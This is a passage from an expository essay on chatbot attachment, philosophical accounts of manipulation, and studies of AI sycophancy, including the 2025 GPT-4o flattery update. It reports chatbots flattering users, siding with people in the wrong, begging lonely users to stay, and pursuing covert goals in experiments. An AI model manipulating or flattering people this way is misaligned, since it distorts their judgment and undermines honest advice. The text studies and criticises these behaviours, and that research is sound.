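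The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The French trial makes the second claim more plausible, because participants were randomly assigned to the conversations. No trial has yet followed people long enough to show whether a small effect over four weeks grows, levels off or disappears.

### Grief when a chatbot changes

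Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot without asking its users, whose reactions show how attached some had become. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed active Replika users about their relationship with the chatbot. A group of 101 people from Reddit forums rated Replika above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. The group was unusual in that its members felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands.

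Another 120 users imagined losing various things forever. They expected to be just as disappointed about losing their favorite app as about losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. On a 100-point scale, they rated their expected mourning at 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand, and 75 for a pet. The users therefore distinguished grief from disappointment at losing a good product, although people are often wrong about how they would feel.

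Users' reactions to two real updates are better evidence. In February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority objected to minors' access to sexual content, Replika's owner removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now asked to change the subject. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which many users had found warmer. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports De Freitas's analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else.

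The updates clearly caused the outcry. The earlier analysis of Replika found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different update in June 2023. The number of upset users is harder to estimate. Negative posts on the Replika forums rose from 23 to 141 a day, but positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60. Many people were evidently posting more than usual, and those with the strongest feelings were probably the most likely to post. The Reddit posts also came from people who were already enthusiasts.

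Some people protested the removal of GPT-4o for reasons other than grief. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 posts from the campaign on X to bring the model back. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional bond with it and 13% described depending on it for work, with 6% doing both. One person who used it as a creative partner called the sudden loss a huge blow to their business. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, which they described as a matter of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few dozen very active people could have shaped these percentages.

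OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days for users who wanted it. When the company moved to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) found some users trying to build their own copies, using the original to train them. That took far more effort than posting a complaint, so it is stronger evidence that they wanted the model. It doesn't show whether they still enjoyed the conversations as much as they once had.

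People can grieve for a chatbot without believing it is a person. The researcher Jaime Banks talked to users of Soulmate, a companion app that had shut down. Scientific American reports that they understood it was software but insisted their feelings about the connection were real. Lai writes that some participants tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others treated it as dead.

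De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can give people a sense of security. He worries that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes designing companions with a planned ending from the start, so that users know what to expect. That might soften the shock of losing a companion, but it would also end some relationships that people would rather keep.

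When a company withdraws a chatbot without warning, it imposes something close to the two-week test of dependence on users. Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Some of these writers may have been in serious trouble, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. But a post written the night after an update can't show whether its writer was sleeping, working and seeing friends a month later. That later outcome matters because someone who grieved for a week and then managed well was attached to the chatbot, while someone who was still struggling to get through the day is more likely to have depended on it.

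## What separates manipulation from useful advice and honest persuasion?

People who are attached to a chatbot have more to lose when it asks something of them. When the widower's companion chatbot replies that it will be lonely without him, he stays another hour, and most people would call that manipulation. Explaining why is harder, because a friend who says "don't go yet, I'll miss you" also plays on his feelings, and few people would object. A doctor who tells him what sleepless nights do to his heart is also trying to change his behavior, partly by frightening him.

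Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists tactics in between, such as guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making people doubt their own judgment. But not everything in between is manipulation. A man who wears a suit to a job interview is neither reasoning with the interviewers nor coercing them, and hardly anyone would say he manipulates them. To define manipulation, we therefore need to identify what makes a guilt trip different from wearing the suit.

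### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulation is hidden, whereas rational persuasion and coercion happen in the open. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own decision. This explains why people feel "played" when they find out they were manipulated.

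The definition covers lies, because a lie works only while the person doesn't know it's a lie. It also covers influence without lies. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements at them. A chatbot hardly needs to detect such moods, because users describe them. Suppose a chatbot waits until a student writes that she feels like a failure, and then recommends an expensive course. Everything it tells her about the course may be true, but she doesn't know that it timed the recommendation to her mood.

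Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can also be completely open. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, involves two colleagues competing for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. In a bad week she relapses and loses the promotion.

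Susser and colleagues anticipated cases of open guilt-tripping and temptation. They suspect that the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the tactic, and they argue that people who notice an influence can take it into account when they decide. That may be true of many clumsy guilt trips. But the colleague in Gorin's example never tried to hide what he was doing, and knowing it did not protect the woman he targeted.

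Klenk also objects to what the definition implies about responsibility. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride stops manipulating as soon as the buyer notices, even though he hasn't changed what he is doing. People might then be tempted to fight manipulation by training customers to be more alert instead of restraining the salesman.

For chatbots, a definition of manipulation also has to specify what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user. A definition that required only a hidden process would be too broad, because almost no user knows how a chatbot arrived at a particular reply, and even help with French verbs could count as manipulation. The narrower definition fits the case of the student and the expensive course. It fits the widower's case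 less well, because the companion's objective is obvious when it begs him to stay.

### Damage to a person's thinking

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message changes what they do without their thinking about it. A chatbot's text can't work that way, because the user has to read and understand it. If "bypassing reason" instead means any influence that isn't an argument, the definition is too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs would count as manipulation, and so would asking a child how he would feel if someone took his toy.

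The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a more precise version in 1996. In his account, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of these standards. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, does this when he leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

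Noggle's account also explains how someone can manipulate with the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about recent crashes. The crashes really happened, but hearing about them makes the listener pay too much attention to a tiny risk and fear it more than the facts warrant.

The account has trouble explaining why pressure can be manipulative. When a teenager nags for a new phone until his parents give in, they know exactly what he wants and believe nothing false. Noggle later broadened his account to say that manipulation induces a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in against one's better judgment. This explains the case of the recovering alcoholic well, but it is less convincing for the parents, who may have sensibly judged that a quiet house is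 worth the price of a phone. Noggle's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether his explanation of pressure will persuade other philosophers.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standards to apply. In an example by Anne Barnhill that Klenk discusses, a father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. He sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty, and she cancels the trip. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard for whether an emotion is fitting, so the father isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which her guilt is probably excessive. An objective standard is easier to apply to a chatbot, which may have no opinion about how guilty anyone should feel. But under that standard, an innocent error about a museum's opening hours could also count as manipulation,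 unless the definition includes a condition about why the chatbot made the error.

### Exploiting a weakness

Joel Rudinow's 1978 analysis, one of the earliest in philosophy, defined manipulation as influencing someone either through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers the false claim about the last coat, the drinks offered to a recovering alcoholic, and the companion's plea to the widower, which works because he is lonely.

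But people sometimes ask others to play on their weaknesses. A runner who can't resist a competition might tell a chatbot to invent a rival and report the rival's times every morning. She has chosen the influence and knows how it works, so it would be odd to call it manipulation. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics.

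Tailored advice and exploitation can also respond to the same weakness, such as the widower's loneliness. To tell them apart, we have to know what the influence is for, and Rudinow's definition doesn't settle that. The definition also joins deception and pressure with an "or" without explaining what they have in common.

### Indifference to whether the person learns anything

On Klenk's own account, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose the method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The car salesman may sincerely believe that the car suits the buyer. He still manipulates if he appeals to the buyer's pride simply because pride sells cars, and would have talked about fuel costs if that had worked better. Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking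 Manipulation*, he explains that he switched to "indifference" because many manipulators plan with great care.

This account suits software particularly well. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes website tools that test several designs and automatically keep the one that sells most. If that design makes a subscription exhausting to cancel, customers face the same obstacle whether or not the owner meant to trick them. On Klenk's account, the design is manipulative because the tool selected it for its effect on sales, without regard to whether it informed customers.

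The account also implies that readers often can't identify manipulation from wording alone. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. Someone might write that to make him think about his diet, or because shamed users open the app more often. The sentence "You promised to give it to me" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Software that scans replies for manipulative phrases couldn't reliably tell such cases apart.

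A drawback of defining manipulation by indifference is that the definition covers a lot of harmless behavior. A woman who tells a joke to cheer up her brother picks it because it will make him laugh, not because it will show him a reason to be cheerful. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and he suspects that this is often permissible. For him, calling something manipulation doesn't by itself condemn it. His position is consistent, but in ordinary speech the word is nearly always a criticism, and the definition leaves open when manipulation is wrong.

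### A definition for testing chatbots

Developers need a definition they can apply to thousands of replies. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, wrote one at Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They treat persuasion as the general term, with rational persuasion and manipulation as kinds of it. Both kinds of output are likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it meets two further conditions:

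- it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information;
- it does so in ways likely to undermine the person's independence of thought, or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

The second condition is needed because people use mental shortcuts constantly. Believing a pharmacist because she is a pharmacist is a shortcut, and usually a good one. Telling a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate makes it sound better than telling him that 10% of patients die. A chatbot that gives only the first figure to get his agreement comes close to manipulation, while one that gives both lets him notice how the wording affects him. Even then it has to put one first, so it can't remove the effect of presentation entirely.

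El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A chatbot might use good arguments to persuade a babysitter to cook a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. The outcome is harmful, but the chatbot has not manipulated anyone. An attempt to manipulate someone can wrong them even if it fails.

They admit that the two kinds of persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and also shames a client about his body. It is sensible to judge the evidence and the shaming separately, because the coach can be right about exercise and still be wrong to shame the client.

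The 2024 definition is based on an output's likely effect and doesn't require that anyone intended that effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts it as the basis for Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, but describes manipulation as "deliberately" getting around a person's capacity to reason. The difference matters little in those experiments, because the researchers gave the model a covert goal, but in everyday use perhaps nobody has given the chatbot such a goal.

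### Can software manipulate without meaning to?

Carroll and colleagues separate two things that people easily run together, an incentive and an intention. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would earn a higher reward in training. Engineers can draw this as a diagram of causes and effects. For a chatbot that developers train on people's ratings, one path might be

reply → rater's mood → rating

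Because the rater's mood affects the reward, the chatbot has an incentive to change that mood. Flattery would do it, and so would a confident tone that hides a mistake. The reward also depends on the reply's accuracy, so the same training rewards honest work too.

An incentive to manipulate doesn't show that a chatbot does so. Training may never produce the flattering reply that would be rewarded, or may end before such replies become common. A chatbot could also manipulate without an incentive. It could produce a manipulative reply by chance, or it may repeat guilt trips from the novels and websites it learned from.

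Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require consciousness. A system intends a behavior if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. One test they describe is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a companion chatbot begs users to stay. Engineers could retrain it in a setting where begging makes people leave sooner. If it stopped, it had probably been begging because that kept users in the conversation. It might only be imitating romantic dialogue from novels if it continued.

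Even a positive result may not settle whether the chatbot meets the definition, because training can turn a successful plea into a habit that the chatbot repeats every night without planning anything at the time. The behavior is systematic, not accidental, but it may not involve the reasoning the definition requires. Klenk's account handles this case better because it lets us ask what function the plea serves instead of what the software intends. If the chatbot makes the plea because pleas lengthen sessions, the plea's function is to keep people talking, not to inform them.

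A training objective is therefore not an intention, though it can explain why a chatbot manipulates. A company's aims can be intentions, because companies consist of people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several sources of the intent behind an AI system, including its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims and the system's foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects resembles the legal test for negligence, where courts consider what people should have expected rather than what they wanted.

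If an online shop told its chatbot to claim that every coat was the last one, the shop used the chatbot to manipulate customers. Suppose instead that a company rewarded its companion chatbot for long sessions, and the chatbot learned to beg users to stay. Nobody at the company chose the begging, but it resulted from a goal the company did choose. The company could have predicted some of the results, since people also plead when they want a guest to stay. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through a mixture of intent and recklessness, by aiming to get their way without caring how. That describes the company fairly well, especially if it sees the pleas in its records and does nothing to stop them.

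Some definitions of manipulation would be too broad if they ignored intent. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system trying random behavior might do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it, which looks more like an accident than manipulation. But they insist that designers remain responsible for safety whatever anyone concludes about a system's intent. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than people usually apply to each other.

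The dispute about intent matters less to the user than it does for deciding whom to blame, because the widower loses the same hour of sleep whether a manager ordered the plea or training produced it.

### Influence for a person's own good

Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend exaggerates a story about him to stop her. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a case much like this. Under most of the accounts above, the friend's exaggeration would still be manipulation, because they define manipulation by its method rather than by who benefits. Barnhill partly disagrees, since she defines manipulation as typically working against the target's interests.

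A common view is that such manipulation is wrong to some degree, but that a good enough result can outweigh the wrong. On this view, the friend may be right to do it, but an honest way would have been better. Susser and colleagues take a similar view of cafeterias that put healthy food at eye level so that customers will choose it without thinking. They consider this plausibly manipulative and possibly justified. They think the harm is to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

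In their chatbot study *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ask first whether an influence is manipulation and only then whether it is wrong. In their experiment, some chatbots had hidden aims that served the user's well-being, while others had hidden aims such as making the user more dependent or encouraging overwork. They also consider how vulnerable the user is, how easily the user could undo the result, and how much power the influencer has.

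Good intentions excuse a chatbot less than they excuse the friend. The friend has presumably tried honest arguments without success, but a chatbot usually hasn't, even though it could easily state its concern in one sentence. It also has only the information the user has given it, so it may be wrong about what is good for them, and a user who doesn't notice the influence can't correct the mistake.

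### Can comfort be honest?

A chatbot can comfort people without manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues reject the view that every appeal to emotion bypasses reason, because emotions carry relevant information and good decisions take them into account. For example, a person who felt no fear on hearing about a gas leak would not be thinking more clearly as a result.

Noggle's standards can be applied to comfort by asking whether the words are true and whether the feeling suits the situation. Suppose a man's dog has died. A chatbot might tell him that it makes sense to feel this bad after twelve years together, which is true and may help him stop thinking he is being ridiculous. But if he has just explained that he put off going to the vet for a month, telling him he did everything he could would soothe him with a falsehood. The chatbot could honestly say instead that many people miss the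 early signs, and that putting off a visit doesn't mean he didn't love the dog.

Klenk's account also allows for honest comfort. He recognizes that people often have good reasons for feelings they haven't deliberated about, so words that help the man see why his grief is normal reveal reasons to him. Words a developer chose only because they keep grieving users subscribed would fail his test, even if they were kind and true.

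Statements about the chatbot's own feelings are harder to defend. Suppose a companion chatbot writes "I missed you all day". A chatbot of the usual kind runs only while it is producing a reply, so it did not spend the day missing anyone. A user who knows this may enjoy the line as fiction, but one who half believes it may cancel dinner with a friend because of it. The chatbot can be just as friendly without the false claim by writing "It's good to hear how the interview went".

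### One message in four versions

The accounts are easier to compare on a single case. Marta, an invented accountant, is working late on a report with a chatbot's help and has complained that she is exhausted. In each version, the chatbot tries to get her to stop, and the company that makes it deliberately designed the message, so intent isn't in doubt.

1. **Open, true and for her sake.** The chatbot writes that it is 11:40, that she has mistyped three figures in half an hour, and that the report isn't due until Friday. It suggests that she finish tomorrow. The designers chose this message because it gives her the reasons for stopping.
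2. **Hidden.** The aim is the same, but the chatbot doesn't mention it. When she asks what comes next, it lists all 31 remaining checks instead of the next one, because long lists make tired people give up. The list is accurate, though most of the checks take only seconds.
3. **False.** The chatbot openly urges her to stop, for her own good, but adds that accountants make four times as many mistakes after eleven at night. The company made that figure up.
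4. **For the company's sake.** The words are exactly those of the first version. But the company wants her to log off because heavy evening use costs it money, and a notice on the screen tells her so. It tried hundreds of messages and kept the one that made the most people leave, which happened to be an honest one.

The table shows whether each version is manipulation on each account.

| Account | 1. Open, true, for her sake | 2. Hidden | 3. False | 4. For the company's sake |
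| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes; she doesn't know the figure is false | No; the notice reveals the aim |
| Faulty beliefs, attention or emotions (Noggle) | No | Probably; the list discourages her more than the work warrants | Yes | No |
| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | No | Yes; it plays on her tiredness | Yes | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
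| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | Probably | Yes | No; the output is the same as in version 1 |

All five agree that the chatbot may try to change Marta's mind, and that a false figure is manipulation even when it gets her to bed. They also broadly agree that the long list is manipulation, though it contains no falsehood. So a user who checks only whether a chatbot's statements are true will miss some manipulation.

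The definitions differ on the fourth version. For Klenk, it is manipulative because the company would have sent Marta any message that worked. Profit alone wouldn't make it manipulative, since a shop can give customers good reasons to buy and still make money. Without the notice, the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* would probably count this version too, because the company's real objective would be hidden from her.

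The first and fourth versions get different verdicts even though their words are identical. The words are probably the better guide for judging one message on one evening, since Marta gets sound advice in both versions. Klenk's question is more useful for judging a product she will use for years. If the company began charging by the hour, the designers of the first version would have no reason to change their message, but the selection process behind the fourth would start to favor whatever kept her at her desk.

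## Why do people trust and act on a chatbot that feels safe and agrees with them?

Marta could check her chatbot's advice against the clock and her deadline. A man who asks whether he owes his brother an apology has no such check, so he may judge the advice partly by how the conversation feels. If the chatbot seems to understand him and never criticizes him, he may tell it more, come to trust it, and then do what it suggests.

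Psychologists had described much of this process in people before chatbots existed. In 1973, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor argued that close bonds form as people tell each other more, on more subjects and in more intimate detail. Later research found that some people encourage others to disclose more by listening attentively. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an attentive, agreeable chatbot can have the same effect. With a chatbot, though, the disclosure goes mostly one way, because the chatbot has no secrets to risk. What the user discloses gives it material for its advice.

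### Which steps have researchers tested?

The best evidence is for the first step, in which agreement makes people feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people. They set up one version of GPT-4o to agree with users and a neutral version to present several points of view. Both had the same instructions about tone, so a friendlier manner is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

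In one of the studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions. Those who got the agreeing version rated it about half a standard deviation higher for understanding and care, and almost three-quarters of a standard deviation higher for recognizing their strengths. They didn't rate its practical advice detectably better.

The longest study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering. People usually prefer to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those whose chatbot agreed with them than among those whose chatbot was neutral. Users of the agreeing chatbot also reported that they intended more strongly to act on its advice.

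Feeling understood could account for 59% of the difference in preference, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and being in a better mood for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. For example, someone who feels understood will often find the conversation helpful too. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's agreement but not the feeling of being understood, so they can't be sure that the feeling caused the change in preference.

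Agreement also affected how people saw their relationships with others. After three weeks, people with the agreeing version spent as much time with others as the neutral group, but were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate study, one conversation with the agreeing version led people to expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them.

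There is less evidence on disclosure. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and an ordinary version had neither. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot over time, disclosed more and became more willing to take its advice. These changes fit the proposed route, but people might also just have been getting used to the chatbot. The researchers don't claim to know whether closeness led to disclosure or the reverse.

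Personalization didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, but the number of personal disclosures rose faster with the version that had a memory, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 for the ordinary one. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either personalized version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot already seems to know them. However, the version with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its different instructions may be a better explanation.

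Agreement makes people feel understood, and probably makes them more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice. No experiment has yet shown that feeling understood leads people to disclose more, or that disclosing more leads them to trust the advice.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

AISI, the British government institute, tested what people do after talking to a chatbot. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

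Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% had followed whatever suggestions came up about their hobbies. The share who followed the chatbot's advice was 77.7% when it had access to people's personal details and 73.6% when it did not. The researchers assigned this access at random, so it probably caused the small difference. But the details came from questionnaires, not from anything people confided because they felt safe.

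Most people followed the advice even when a lot depended on it. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had acted on the advice. The rate was also above 60% for advice that was hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have large consequences. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their trust to the stakes.

The trial doesn't show that people trusted the chatbot too much, though that worry is reasonable. The chatbot's advice was mostly sound. Only 0.09% of its messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. By Lee and See's criterion, people who follow good advice are relying on it appropriately. Testing whether people could spot bad advice would have meant giving them some, which would have been hard to justify ethically. The trial also had no human advisers for comparison. People reported their own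 behavior, so some may have claimed to follow advice they had forgotten.

The advice did not make people any happier than talking about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but so did people in the control group who followed suggestions about a hobby. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

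The trial is only weak evidence that agreement makes people act. Overall, people were no more likely to follow advice from more sycophantic conversations. When the researchers later split sycophancy into several parts, flattery was associated with following the advice more often. But they had not planned that analysis, and testing several parts can produce a link by chance.

### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

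A person can follow sound advice and come to no harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at cases where the chatbot's support was undeserved. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, approved of what users had done or planned to do. They left out replies that took no clear position, so the rate was

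approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

They report that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, a larger gap than a rise from 40% to 60%. On general requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and a chart in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* shows the models between 38 and 55 percentage points higher. The average gap was 48 points, so the typical model approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

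The models also approved of behavior that most people would criticize. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. One writer had left a bag of trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included forging a supervisor's signature.

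Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such replies. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the reply took their side.

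| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. Even then, people felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

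People nevertheless rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15% higher for quality, and they trusted the chatbot's competence and integrity more. They were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

### Does the friendly tone matter, or the agreement?

Making replies sound less human and telling people they came from an AI made no detectable difference to these effects. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a flat, machine-like one, but approval changed people's judgments about equally in both. In the next experiment, they told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People who believed it came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced their view of the conflict just as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

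Unearned agreement therefore seems to cause the harm, whether or not the tone is friendly. That conclusion applies to a short reply about one conflict. The study doesn't rule out that months of warmth would make people more receptive, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment over four weeks.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of agreement alone, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval rather than with silence or a neutral reply. Some of the gap must come from people who reconsidered after criticism. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one in an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. For someone who was in the wrong, much of the harm may come from missing criticism that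 would have helped. Staying neutral may not prevent this, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raises the further objection that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people respond in ordinary life, where they flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use, so developers need to balance support with constructive disagreement. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the letter's main points in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

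In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard fits a chatbot, because people use the same chatbot as an editor, an assistant and an adviser. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their standard because users often expect a neutral outside opinion. Paid online workers and Reddit users gave similar results, but the researchers don't know whether close friends would too.

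Meng's point makes it harder to say exactly how much more sycophantic chatbots are than people. It doesn't affect the three experiments, because they compared two kinds of reply and didn't depend on how often friends flatter each other. Unlike a chatbot, a friend who takes someone's side may also know the brother and have to see them both at the next wedding.

### Warmth can make a chatbot less accurate

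Cheng and colleagues changed a reply's tone without changing its verdict, but training a model to be warmer may also change its verdicts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer, with instructions to preserve the facts. They trained the models on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

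The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals on all four sets of questions. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, although the abstract gives it as 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad. In one example, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

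The training didn't seem to erase knowledge from the models, since nearly all of them did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, error rates stayed similar or fell, so training itself didn't cause the errors. They suggest the models may have learned from human writing that kindness and agreement go together, since people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings.

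This result is compatible with Cheng's. A warm tone may not make readers easier to mislead with a given reply, but training a model for warmth can make it produce more misleading replies. Kirk and colleagues also saw sycophancy rise when they steered a model toward warmth by a different method. The trade-off may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, but they haven't tested this. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, caused smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy.

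### How a thumbs-up can train flattery

Developers can also produce sycophancy without asking for warmth. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

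Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT as an additional reward in training, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. To see how this can go wrong, suppose that the developers combine the two scores as

R = (1 − w)·M + w·U

where M is the score from the main reward signal, U is how much users like the reply, and w is the weight on users' ratings. The numbers here are invented. A man asks whether to send his boss an angry e-mail. A candid reply advises him to wait and scores 1.0 on M but only 0.2 on U. A flattering reply praises his courage and scores 0.9 on M and 0.5 on U.

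With no weight on users' ratings, the candid reply leads by 0.1. With a weight of one half, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, scoring 0.7 to the candid reply's 0.6. If the two replies start out equally common and β is 0.1, as in the earlier example of the business plan, this change in weight raises the share of flattering replies from 27% to 73%. The replies themselves are the same in both cases, and the main signal still scores the candid one higher.

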